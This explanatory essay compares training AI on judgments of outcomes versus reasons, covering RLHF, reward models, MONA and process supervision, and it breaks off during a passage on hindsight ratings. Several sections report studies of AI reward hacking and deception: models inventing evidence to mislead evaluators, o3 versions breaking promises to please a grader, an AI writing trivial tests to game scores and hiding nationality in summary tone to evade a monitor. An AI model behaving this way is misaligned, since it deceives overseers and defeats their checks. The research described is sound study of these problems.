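# Should AI Systems Learn from Human Preferences over Outcomes or over Reasons?

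## What feedback on outcomes and feedback on reasons are

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learn to predict the next word across an enormous amount of text. That alone does not make a usable assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook, gives the example of a large model at this stage that was given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It answered George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and a treaty on new varieties of plants. Developers therefore train the model further on judgments of what it writes, many made by people and the rest by other AI models.

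Outcome feedback is a judgment of a finished answer or result that ignores how the system reached it, such as that one reply is better than another or that a sum is correct. Feedback on reasons concerns the steps that led to an answer, the faults in it, a person's reasons for preferring it, or the principle it should follow. The difference matters whenever a system reaches a good answer in a bad way, or a person picks an answer for reasons they would not defend.

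### Learning from choices between two answers

Preference learning means training a system on people's choices between alternatives, usually two answers. People often find it much easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an ideal one. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a second model, the reward model, to these choices and then train the AI to score well on it.

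Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed that AI systems could learn to control simulated robots and play Atari games from people's choices between short video clips. Contractors watched two clips of one or two seconds each and picked the better one, which took them three to five seconds. About an hour of human feedback taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, a movement nobody had a ready scoring rule for. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to OpenAI's language model GPT-3 and called the resulting models InstructGPT.

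GPT-3 was first trained to imitate replies that contractors had written. A team of about 40 contractors then ranked between four and nine replies to the same prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) give an example of such a pair in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians. When asked who is president of South Africa, one model answered "Jacob Zuma", while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking recent sources. The person comparing them preferred the Ramaphosa reply. The training record consists of the question, the two replies and which one was preferred.

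The reward model assigns each reply a score, r. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, turns the gap between two scores into the probability that a person prefers reply A to reply B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Suppose the Ramaphosa reply scores 2.5 and the Zuma reply 1.5. The gap is 1, and 1/(1 + exp(−1)) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that people will choose the Ramaphosa reply about 73% of the time. With no gap the prediction is 50%, and with a gap of 3 it is 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points is used to estimate how likely one is to beat the other.

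Fitting the reward model means adjusting its scores until the predictions match the recorded choices as closely as possible. The misfit for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the reply the person chose. In the example, the misfit is about 0.31 if the person picked Ramaphosa and 1.31 if they picked Zuma, so a surprising choice moves the scores much more. The predictions depend only on the gaps between scores, so adding 100 to every score would leave them unchanged. This is why, as Liu and colleagues point out, comparisons show only relative quality. The reply a person chooses may still be bad if both replies in the pair are.

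Last, the developers train the language model. It writes replies, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely. Reward models contain errors, and this process tends to favor replies that score well because of those errors. Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty from the score for drifting from the starting model. The penalty is a constant β times the natural logarithm of how many times more likely the reply has become. A reply that is twice as likely as it was under the starting model loses 0.69β.

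Contractors preferred the replies of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. But Ouyang and colleagues state that they aligned the models to a small group, their labelers and researchers, and they make no claim about human values at large. The labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, which Ouyang and colleagues consider high for such a task. A single score per reply cannot represent what the dissenters wanted, so the method can only treat their choices as noise. The method also relies on revealed preference, the idea from economics that choices show what people want. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) disputes this idea, arguing that people construct preferences out of reasons and values.

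Besides comparisons between pairs of responses, outcome feedback includes ratings from 1 to 5 and thumbs up or down. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the result without a person. An outcome reward model learns from labels that mark the final answer right or wrong. Lambert explains that the usual design applies that one label to every word of the solution, so an arithmetic slip on the way to a correct answer is labeled correct.

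### Steps, rationales, critiques and principles

*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) arranges training methods by how much they compress a judgment, from a full written critique to a preference expressed as a single number. Feedback on reasons is mostly closer to the written critique, though labels on reasoning steps are nearly as brief as a verdict on an outcome.

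Step labels apply to a chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. A person or a program marks each step as correct, neutral or incorrect, and a process reward model learns to predict the marks. This is process feedback, a judgment of the plan or steps that lead to an answer. Each mark applies only to its own step, and Lambert notes that a step can be correct without being on the path to a solution.

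A rationale is a person's written explanation of why they chose one answer over another. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the chipmaker NVIDIA, presents a dataset of over 40,000 comparisons with rationales. Three to five people judged each pair of answers on a six-point scale and explained their choice in 10 to 50 words.

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from robotics of how a short stated reason can help. Someone wants a robot arm to pick up a box big enough for toys. Every comparison is between a large red box and a small blue one, and the person always prefers the large red one. A reward model can fit all of these choices by scoring colour, and will then score a small red box above a large blue one. The reason "because it picks up the large box" rules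 out colour as the explanation. Hwang and colleagues turn that sentence into a direction in the model's internal space of features and train the reward model to account for the choice along that direction.

A critique is a written statement, by a person or a model, of what is right or wrong in an output. Critiques can be very specific, as in this example from Tayal and colleagues: "Step 3 has an error; try dividing by 2, not 4". Some reward models now write a critique of two replies before naming the better one. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *EnGRICH* that training these models only on whether they pick the better reply often rewards worthless critiques, because a model that guesses between two replies is right half the time.

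A helper model is used to score the judge's critique as well. It learns from a small set of human critiques to list the points a good critique should cover, then marks each point as matched, missing or misstated. If m points match, u are missing and e are misstated, the critique scores 2m / (2m + u + 2e). With three matched, one missing and one misstated, the score is 6/9, or about 0.67. The judge receives this bonus only when its verdict is right, because otherwise it could be rewarded for a critique that sounds good but supports the wrong choice.

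People can give feedback indirectly by writing principles for a model to apply. In constitutional AI, a method from Claude's developer Anthropic, the model criticises and revises its own answers using questions such as "Is the answer truthful?", and it also picks the better of two answers by similar standards. Such principles mostly describe acceptable output, but they include more about the reasons when their authors add a justification. For example, the rule "Do not tell patients to stop a medicine on your own authority" could be followed by "because stopping some medicines suddenly is dangerous, and a doctor can plan a safe reduction". Whoever applies the rule can then use the justification to work out when the rule no longer fits.

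The two kinds of feedback are not always clearly separate. Rubrics, which are lists of criteria for one prompt, can assess either outcomes or reasons. Lambert reproduces a rubric that requires exactly five museum artifacts, which a grader can count in the finished reply. A criterion for physics questions in the same book assesses the reasoning, because it requires the answer to work through the energy at each stage.

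### Two replies to a patient

A patient asks a chatbot whether to stop taking a drug that is dangerous to quit suddenly. The patient sounds reluctant to stop because the drug helps. Two AI systems reply that the patient should not stop before seeing a doctor. The cautious system gives this answer because sudden withdrawal is dangerous, while the flattering system gives it because the patient seems to want to hear it. A rater who looks only at verdicts is right to score the replies the same, because both give the same advice.

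The patient then adds that the doctor has already advised stopping and has supplied a safe schedule for reducing the dose. The schedule avoids the danger of sudden withdrawal, so the cautious system now tells the patient to follow it. The patient still sounds reluctant to stop, so the flattering system repeats its advice to stay on the drug, which now contradicts the doctor's advice.

The cautious system has what philosophers call reasons-responsiveness, the capacity to recognise reasons and to change what one does when they change. A rater who judged only verdicts could have told which system had this capacity from the second exchange, but not from the first. Outcome feedback can therefore help here, but only if someone thinks of the case and includes it in the training data.

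### Whose reasons, and of what kind

"Reasons" can mean the rater's reasons for preferring a reply or the AI's reasons for giving it. A rationale records the rater's reasons, while labels on a chain of thought concern the AI's. These can differ: a rater may prefer the flattering system's reply because it is safe, although safety played no part in producing it. Training on that rater's rationale can teach a reward model that safety matters in medical advice, but it does not show whether the AI trained with that reward model gives safe advice for the sake of safety.

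Philosophers also separate normative reasons from motivating ones. A normative reason counts in favour of an action or belief, as T. M. Scanlon and Derek Parfit put it. A motivating reason is the consideration an agent acts on. In the patient's first message, the danger of withdrawal is a normative reason to stay on the drug for now, even if nobody notices it. It is also the cautious system's motivating reason. The flattering system acts on the patient's apparent wishes, which are a poor guide to whether the drug is safe to stop.

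A program's "motive" can mean only the feature of the situation that in fact determines its answer, so that changing the feature would change the answer. Some readers will object to giving a program motives in the ordinary sense, since a turn of the key explains why a car starts without being the car's motive.

The reasons a system states can differ from what produced its answer. Because people respond better to a reply that includes a medical reason, the flattering system might well write that sudden withdrawal is dangerous. Stated reasoning is faithful if it reports what actually produced the answer, so the flattering system's reasoning would not be faithful.

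People's rationales raise the same worry. For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), an earlier dataset in the NVIDIA series, researchers used a language model to sort the raters' justifications by topic. Only 5.9% mentioned style and 1.4% mentioned how closely a reply echoed the prompt, although earlier studies had found that both substantially influence human judgment. The researchers attribute this to their instructions, which told raters to focus on substance. That may be right, but style may also have influenced raters who didn't mention it, and counting mentions can't distinguish between these explanations.

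### From a click to endorsement

Verdicts and reasons are both evidence of what people would want from an AI if they thought about it. The usual term is endorsement, which means approval that a person would keep after informed reflection, as distinct from a momentary choice. Two ideas from philosophy make this concept more specific.

In his 1971 essay "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person", Harry Frankfurt distinguished ordinary desires from higher-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires. An addict may crave a drug and also wish to be rid of the craving. If the addict takes the drug, that choice reflects a craving the addict does not endorse. In a milder version of the same conflict, a patient can enjoy reassurance and still not want that enjoyment to decide what medical advice they get.

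John Rawls's reflective equilibrium, from *A Theory of Justice* (1971), is more of a procedure. A person starts from the judgments they are most confident of, made calmly and with no stake in the result, and looks for principles that account for them. When a principle and a judgment conflict, the person revises one or the other, and keeps adjusting until the whole set fits together. Rawls was writing about justice, but a rater could do the same with medical replies. Suppose the rater prefers the warmer of two replies and also believes that advice should not vary with the patient's mood. If the warmth came from telling the patient what they hoped to hear, the rater has to revise the preference or the belief.

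Ordinary RLHF has no step for any of this. Lambert mentions a minority of economists who think preferences are prohibitively hard to measure, partly because people have "preferences over their own preferences", and adds that RLHF does not reflect this view. A rater with three to five seconds can judge a backflip but has little time to reflect on medical advice. The instructions to raters can also differ from what the developers themselves would endorse. Ouyang and colleagues told labelers to prioritize helpfulness to the user when collecting training data, but to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation, "since this is what we really care about".

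In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic doubt about whether RLHF data reflect genuine preferences. Drawing on sixty years of survey research, they argue that some ratings are non-attitudes, meaning that the rater has no view but answers anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Other raters form a preference on the spot from whatever stands out, much as people choose differently when they hear "90% survival rate" and "10% mortality rate". When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts. That is a large share to depend on which raters are included, though it does not show that the remaining majority is right. They also accept that when one reply is clearly better, an ordinary comparison probably captures a stable preference.

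For Ghafouri and colleagues, a genuine preference tends to hold steady over time, survive rewording, predict what the person does and fit with related attitudes. Endorsement requires more, since an addict's craving is also steady, survives rewording and predicts behaviour very well. The same might be true of a patient's taste for reassurance. To find out whether the patient would stand by it, someone has to lay out the facts and ask why they want reassurance. The patient also has to think before answering, because a hasty answer is no better evidence than a hasty click.

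## The case for learning from judgments of outcomes

Asking people for reasons takes time, and many people cannot give good ones. A reader can tell that a translation sounds natural, or that a joke works, without being able to explain why. Defenders of outcome feedback want AI systems to learn directly from these judgments. If readers had to justify each judgment, the system might learn from their poor explanations instead.

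People who judge only results also do not need to understand how the system reached them. A patient knows whether a headache has gone without knowing any pharmacology. This matters more when a system is better at the task than its supervisor. In a 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that a professional commentator at first took for a mistake, in a game it went on to win. A supervisor scoring each move might well have marked it down. AlphaGo had learned partly from wins and losses in games against itself, so an unusual move could be credited if it helped to win. Training on final answers alone has also worked well in mathematics.

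There is also a moral argument. Developers who train on people's choices do not have to decide what is good for those people. This argument draws on two ideas from twentieth-century economics.

### Choice as the measure of a person's good

In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed basing the theory of consumer behaviour on purchases alone, without assumptions about the satisfaction buyers feel. Suppose apples cost $1 and loaves cost $2, and a shopper with $10 buys four apples and three loaves. Six apples and two loaves would also have cost $10, so the shopper has revealed a preference for the first basket. The next week apples cost $2 and loaves cost $1, so the first basket costs $11 and the second $14. If the shopper now buys the second basket, the two choices contradict each other, because the shopper could still have afforded the first basket. Samuelson's theory assumes that consumers do not contradict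 themselves in this way.

The theory can show that a shopper's choices are consistent, but not that they are good for the shopper. John Harsanyi supplied the moral premise in his 1977 essay "Morality and the Theory of Rational Behavior". His principle of preference autonomy holds that a person's own wants and preferences are the final test of what is good or bad for that person. Under this principle, outsiders cannot overrule someone's preferences merely because their own are different.

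Reward models belong to the same tradition. Dong, Yu and Poupart point out in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) that these models rely on the economists' random-utility model, which treats each choice as the result of a hidden score plus chance. However, the pooled choices of many people can form cycles that no single score fits.

Preference autonomy supports learning from users' ratings of their own conversations much more directly than it supports ordinary RLHF, in which contractors mostly judge replies meant for strangers. A contractor's preference for blunt answers is evidence about what is good for the contractor, but it is little evidence about what is good for a user who would rather have gentle ones.

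### Nine hundred comparisons for a backflip

The backflip experiment by Christiano and colleagues is the classic demonstration that people can teach a goal just by recognising it. The researchers compared 900 pairs of clips of a simulated one-legged robot in less than an hour, while the robot practised for about 70 simulated hours. It learned to flip, land upright and repeat the movement. The researchers could not have demonstrated the flip in that body, and they did not have to work out which joint should push when.

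To write the reward by hand, someone would have had to define "a good backflip" in terms of the robot's sensor readings, such as its height and the speed of each joint. Christiano and colleagues thought it was unclear how to do this for behaviours like this, and they warned that a simple formula often produces behaviour that scores well but isn't what anyone wanted. OpenAI's 2017 announcement of the work, *Learning from human preferences*, describes the backflip as "simple to judge but challenging to specify".

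The flip could also be specified by hand, though. The researchers spent two hours writing a reward function that rewarded backward rotation, more so when the robot was higher up, with small adjustments for joint motion and sliding backwards. It had no term for landing upright. The robot did learn to flip, but the researchers found the result much less elegant than the flip trained on comparisons. The comparisons took about half as long, though the people who made them also judged the result.

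The method also nearly matched training on the real scoring rule across a set of standard simulated robotics tasks, using 700 human comparisons per task. Results on Atari games were more mixed. In the racing game Enduro, people gave credit for progress towards passing other cars, and the system did better than one trained by a comparable method on the game's own score. In Q*bert, it never got past the first level, possibly because the clips were too short for people to follow what was happening.

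In a more worrying failure from OpenAI's announcement, a robot that was supposed to grasp objects learned to put its hand between the camera and the object. It only appeared to be holding the object, but the evaluators approved. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

### Wrong answers that look right

White lines made the robot hand's errors visible, but errors in a long argument or a computer program are harder to expose. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF teaches models to produce errors that people miss. One model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, while another wrote programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer with access to the passage, or ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run on their own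 test cases. They earned more for correct verdicts.

After RLHF, evaluators approved more of the output, although it was barely more likely to be correct. On the reading questions, they approved 65.1% of wrong answers with one reward model, up from 41.0%, and 70.2% with another, up from 46.7%. They approved 47.9% of wrong programs, up from 29.6%. The reading model had become better at inventing evidence and at sticking to one line of argument. The programs had become harder to read, and some passed every test the evaluator wrote while failing most of the full set.

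The reading experiment had serious faults. Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll examined the code and reported in ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* that the reward models scored answers without seeing the passage. The AI saw only the opening, which in roughly 87% of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question. A model trained this way can learn to give convincing answers but not correct ones. When they gave the whole passage to both the AI and the reward model and switched to a newer language model, RLHF raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They tested this with only one of the two reward models and did not repeat the study with human evaluators.

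The figures for reading questions are therefore probably higher than competent RLHF would produce. The programming result is more reliable, although the code also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. As a check, Wen and colleagues also rewarded models for being correct instead of for seeming correct. Accuracy improved, and evaluators missed far fewer errors than after ordinary RLHF. Both groups' results suggest that outcome feedback goes wrong when the judge cannot tell whether the outcome is good.

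Fluri, Chandna and Carroll accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, and they note that this has happened in commercial systems trained on user feedback. This complicates the argument from autonomy, because the users who have the best claim to judge what is good for them are also the people a system trained on their ratings gains most from flattering.

### Siding with the grader

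Even someone who judges results accurately may not find out what a model is responding to. Like the two systems advising the patient, a model that does what its developers intend and one that does whatever earns a high score can give the same answers. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run without safety training, then trained two copies of each version on invented documents about what its grader (the automatic process that scores it) rewards.

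In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Each copy then faced a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and could finish only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often each copy broke it.

| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
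|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it had learned about its grader. The same trend appeared in trivial coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. When the grader's wishes conflicted with those of users or leadership, later versions followed the grader more often. When the conflict in the documents was between users and leadership instead, the results changed much less over the run, so the models had not simply become more responsive to everyone's wishes.

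This result comes from one training run, tested mostly on short coding tasks. The grader was also a program, so the result may not carry over to training on human verdicts. Højmark and colleagues suspect that training on outcomes is the main cause, but they did not compare it with training on steps. A model graded on its steps could presumably also learn to do whatever the grader rewards. Still, their result undermines the inference from good scores to good motives, where "motive" again means whatever in fact determines the model's answer.

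### What people click on and what they say they want

Social media companies have applied revealed preference on a huge scale. Their ranking systems predict which posts a user will like, share, answer or linger over, and treat that behaviour as a sign the user wants to see such posts. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, checked this assumption against what users said. In February 2023 they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each of 806 users, and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They then asked each user about these tweets, including whether the user wanted to see more like them.

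Users rated the ranked tweets slightly higher overall than those in the plain chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations (a measure of how widely ratings vary). But they rated the ranked political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological ones. The political tweets that the ranking picked were also much angrier, and the ranked feed as a whole left people feeling worse about the other political side. Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranking made people spend more time on the site, so it was a success as measured by behaviour.

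These effects are small, apart from the one on anger, and the participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. A later study found a similar conflict with people's broader values. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked 715 American users of X, as Twitter is now called, how much they cared about values such as tradition, caring and achievement. They compared each person's ranking with the values in that person's feed, on a scale from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for opposite ones. Posts from the accounts people followed scored 0.30, but the values the feed promoted among those posts scored −0.15.

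Replies may explain the difference. People mostly liked and reposted things that fitted their values, but their replies fitted much less well, and Democrats' replies ran slightly against their values. People often reply in order to argue. Yet X's published code gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, so an angry reply could lead X to show the person more of whatever provoked it. Epstein and colleagues recorded few replies and have not tested this mechanism directly. If they are right, the company misread its users' behaviour, because the choices to follow an account, like a post and argue with it are evidence of different things.

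Neither study supports feedback on reasons. A user who says they want more tweets like this one is also judging a finished result without explaining why. Milli and colleagues compared two kinds of outcome feedback, one of which gave the user a moment to think.

### Better-informed verdicts

Defenders of outcome feedback can therefore reply that developers have been measuring outcomes badly. Developers could give evaluators the full passage, more time and better tools, or wait until the consequences are visible before collecting feedback. Calmer conditions might also make raters less likely to change their minds from one day to the next. More time alone is not enough. In the reading experiment, one reward model was trained on judgments made without a time limit, and the language model trained with it still became more misleading. The reply is also weaker against the o3 result, since a better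 grader would not change a model's habit of doing whatever it predicts the grader will reward.

Harsanyi anticipated part of this reply by distinguishing manifest preferences from true ones. Manifest preferences show in a person's behaviour and may rest on false beliefs, careless thinking or strong emotion. True preferences are those the person would have with all the relevant facts, the most careful reasoning and a state of mind suited to choosing well. In his view, only true preferences determine what is good for the person.

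In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt described a procedure for reaching something similar, which he called cognitive psychotherapy. A person brings the relevant facts to mind repeatedly, vividly and at the right moments, and a desire is rational if it survives this. Brandt wanted the process to contain no value judgments, so nobody may use praise, prestige or rewards to push the person towards a conclusion.

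The patient deciding about the drug would take in all the medical facts and then have time to think before giving a verdict. The developer would record the verdict without anyone having to ask for the patient's reasons or judge them. This seems clearly better than a quick click, and it leaves the decision with the patient.

But it gives up part of the original position, because Samuelson's method relied on purchases, which anyone can observe. Nobody can observe what a fully informed patient would have chosen, so someone has to decide what "informed" means and then estimate the choice. Suppose one patient watches a vivid film of the drug's long-term side effects and another watches an equally vivid film of the illness it treats. Both films are accurate, but the two patients may well choose differently. Even if both patients watch both films, someone must decide how long each film should run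 and what else to include. Those are judgments about which facts count in favour of a choice and how much, and so about normative reasons.

Harsanyi also excluded preferences that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice when adding up what is good for society. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked each user's tweets by what the user said they wanted, hostility towards the user's own side fell but hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. They had only about twenty tweets per user, so results on a real feed might differ. If they held, Harsanyi would probably want to discount some of those wishes, however calm and well informed the users were, and the grounds for doing so could not come from the users' choices.

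A defender can accept all this and still collect only verdicts. The developers would set the conditions in advance, including which facts people are given and how much time they have, and would openly debate whether those conditions were fair. The harder problem is that the relevant facts may include how the AI reached its answer. A patient who learned that the flattering system recommended the drug only because the patient seemed to want it would have good reason to trust the advice less, even if every word of it was true, and the patient's verdict would then depend on the system's reasons as well as the outcome.

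## The case for judging an AI's plan before its results are known

People can judge advice before they know its results. A doctor who reads the flattering system's second reply can see that it contradicts the safe schedule and rate it poorly before the patient takes another pill. Some decisions can only be judged this way, because their results arrive too late to help or never become clear.

In 2022 Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of Ought, which was building an AI research assistant, turned this into a general argument. They wanted developers to supervise how AI systems reach their results and to rely as little as possible on the results.

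### Ought's argument for supervising process

Stuhlmüller and Byun place AI systems on a spectrum. At the outcome-based end, developers adjust the whole system at once towards whatever produces better final results. At the process-based end, they divide the task into steps that people understand and supervise each step directly.

An AI that advises a business could be trained at any point on this spectrum. An outcome-based adviser would learn from the returns that followed past trades, product launches and hires. A process-based adviser would imitate decisions that a human supervisor, using AI tools to check them, judged good in advance. A mixed adviser would do the same, but would use predicted long-term returns to choose between options that looked about equally good.

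People already trust a lot of work because of how it was done. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it, although they had no record of similar telescopes. Someone reading a review of research on iron supplements can't look up the right answer, but can check whether the reviewer used only well-run randomised trials on similar people.

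The first argument for judging process is that outcomes are often unavailable. Developers can easily measure whether an AI kept someone watching videos or won them over in a short conversation, but not whether it was right about the effects of a vaccine or a policy over thirty years. If AI learns only from outcomes, it will probably get better at persuasion sooner than at policy. Stuhlmüller and Byun think policy should come first.

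Their second argument is that AI systems can game outcome measures. A measure records whether things seem good, and tampering with it may be easier for a capable system than doing the job. The robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object is a harmless example. Stuhlmüller and Byun worry that much more capable systems could compromise sensors or corrupt institutions.

Stuhlmüller and Byun concede that on any single measure, training the whole system on results almost always does better. In language and image recognition, systems trained this way replaced more structured ones. They hoped that process-based systems might resist this pressure through a rule against changes that made their parts harder to understand. A reader objected that the people maintaining such a system would have strong reasons to drop the rule. The objection seems right to me about what companies would do, but it doesn't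 show that dropping the rule would be wise.

### How MONA cuts the link to later results

Scoring an AI's steps does not by itself stop it from gaming the outcome. If training still aims at the total score for the whole task, the AI can learn steps that look fine and set up a high score later. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, proposes a way to prevent this, called "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval".

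After the AI takes an action, an overseer, either a person or another model, forecasts how useful it will be for the rest of the task, without looking at what it leads to. Training then makes the action more or less likely according to that forecast plus any reward the action earned immediately. Each action is treated as a separate problem, so nothing that happens later changes the credit it receives.

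Write s for the situation, a for the action, r for the reward and i for the current step out of T. Leaving out the usual discount on later rewards, the two methods choose the action that maximises:

Ordinary reinforcement learning: r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + E[rᵢ₊₁ + … + r_T]

MONA: r_immediate(sᵢ, aᵢ) + r_approval(sᵢ, aᵢ)

E means the expected value. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the current action with later rewards that the AI actually receives in training. MONA replaces those later rewards with the overseer's forecast.

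In one of the paper's experiments, an AI writes ten tests for a program and then writes the program. Another model scores the tests for correctness but not thoroughness, and the program's score depends on how many of the AI's own tests it passes. Suppose thorough tests and trivial tests both score 0.9, but the program then scores 0.6 on the thorough ones and 1 on the trivial ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the trivial tests because their total is 1.9 rather than 1.5. MONA rewards the test-writing using only the tests' own score, which is 0.9 either way, so the AI has no reason to make its tests easy.

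In the experiment, the AI did roughly this under ordinary training. When asked for a program to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, each on an already sorted list, and then wrote a program that returned the list unchanged. The AI trained with MONA wrote a program that sorted the list, and it did better overall on tests the researchers had withheld.

A second experiment used invented loan applications. The AI earned a reward of 1 for accepting a Welsh applicant or rejecting an English one, and −1 otherwise. The applicant's finances pointed to the rewarded decision 70% of the time. The AI first summarised the application, with a monitor penalising any hint of nationality, and then accepted or rejected the applicant from the summary alone. Without using nationality, it could average at most 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4.

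Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the AI's score above 0.4, while the monitor's penalty stayed below 0.002 out of 1. The AI had hidden nationality in the tone of its summaries. For a Welsh teacher who earned $61,468 and spent $61,113, it reported a very low debt-to-income ratio. When the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", it warned that the same figures left very little disposable income. Trained with MONA on the same rewards, the AI scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality made little difference.

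The monitor probably did not cause the hiding. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's score, so it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the AI still used tone. They suspect the AI was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training.

For MONA to work, the overseer's approval must not depend on what actually happens. Farquhar and colleagues tested this by having a separate, unchanging model make the loan decision and using its decision as the approval score for the summary. The AI learned to sway that model through tone, and nationality affected decisions again. Even a skilled forecaster can cause this problem. Traders betting on the result might notice the nationality hidden in the summary and correctly predict a high reward, and an overseer who relied on their prediction would approve the summary.

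MONA also does not prevent tricks that fit into a single step. Farquhar and colleagues give flattery as an example, so the method would not stop the flattering system from telling the patient what they want to hear. The researchers also did not recommend MONA for the systems of January 2025, because they thought developers could still detect and correct most of those systems' tricks.

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tested a weaker overseer in another of the original MONA paper's settings, a small grid where an AI should push one box into a hole. It can cheat by blocking a camera and pushing in two boxes. In the original results, the AI cheated 91.5% of the time under ordinary reinforcement learning and never under MONA with an ideal overseer. With an overseer that had learned from examples, the AI never cheated in Heath's best run, but it did the job properly only 11.9%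 of the time, compared with 99.9% under the ideal overseer. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, while the original runs took about a million. An AI that usually fails at the task has little opportunity to cheat, so this result is weak evidence about whether imperfect overseers are safe.

### Why the overseer has to understand the plan

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, agrees in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA* (2023) that judging plans in advance blocks one route to disaster. Suppose an AI does something slightly manipulative that helps with its task, and nobody notices. Ordinary training rewards the manipulation, and over time the AI becomes bolder and better at it. If auditors score each proposal before anyone carries it out, the manipulation's later success can't reinforce it.

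But the auditors see only the proposal, and the AI may have spent five hours on hidden reasoning before suggesting a single email. Byrnes therefore finds the term "process-based" close to a "shell game". In its own version, Ought tries to keep each hidden piece of reasoning small. Training also rewards proposals for looking better than they are. And an AI that has acquired harmful long-term goals could pass every audit until it had a chance to act on them.

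Byrnes's main complaint is that the method would make a powerful AI much less capable. Suppose an AI is designing an aeroplane and proposes asking a bolt supplier what temperature the factory uses to temper its steel. The question could be excellent or a waste of time. Because training rewards only how the proposal looks, the auditor must pick the useful question out of a thousand similar ones. To do that, the auditor would need to know metallurgy and most of the design so far, and at worst would have to redo much of the project. An auditor without this knowledge will reward questions that merely sound useful, and the AI will learn to ask those.

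Some proposals are hard even for an expert to judge. An AI might ask to spend $225 on a laser safety standard, saying it is unsure of the rules, and the auditor cannot check whether that is true. Farquhar and colleagues also accept that AlphaGo's surprising move against Lee Sedol would have been very hard to learn from judgments made before the result was known.

Byrnes suspects that such an AI might not achieve anything significant. I think this goes too far, because judging a plan is often easier than making one. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval correctly forecasts how well an expert would do from each point onwards, a perfectly trained MONA system does at least as well as the expert. The overseer can also sometimes correct a mistaken approval. In the discussion under a blog post by Farquhar, Lindner and Shah, also called *MONA*, one of the three gives the example of an AI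 booking a restaurant table. If the overseer wrongly approves a click on the menu, they can approve going back at the next step.

Still, the overseer could have booked the table without help. Byrnes's objection is much stronger for work that the overseer could not do or follow, which is where a very capable AI would be most useful. Byrnes also warns that the argument assumes future AI will learn somewhat like a brain, and may not apply to language models.

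### Judging advice after seeing what it led to

The AI can also distort the overseer's forecast. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *RLHS* that people who rate advice immediately are partly rating their own prediction of how things will go, which the advice has just influenced. In their alternative, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, a model simulates the consequences and the rater sees them before rating the advice.

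They tested this mainly on shopping assistants. A customer might need a television with 8K resolution and have three to choose from, but only the assistant can see the full specifications. In the ordinary version, the customer talks to the assistant, decides whether to buy and rates the service. In the hindsight version, the customer finds out whether the purchase meets the requirement before rating the service. During training, a language model simulated the customers and generated the consequences and the ratings.

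In one example, the assistant trained on immediate ratings claimed that two of the televisions had 8K resolution. None did, and the assistant trained with hindsight told the customer so.

Liang and colleagues then tested both kinds of assistant with 200 people. They scored the real benefit as 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying something without the required feature. For a suitable purchase, they divided the lowest price of any suitable option by the price paid, so paying $1,000 when $800 would have been enough scores 0.8.

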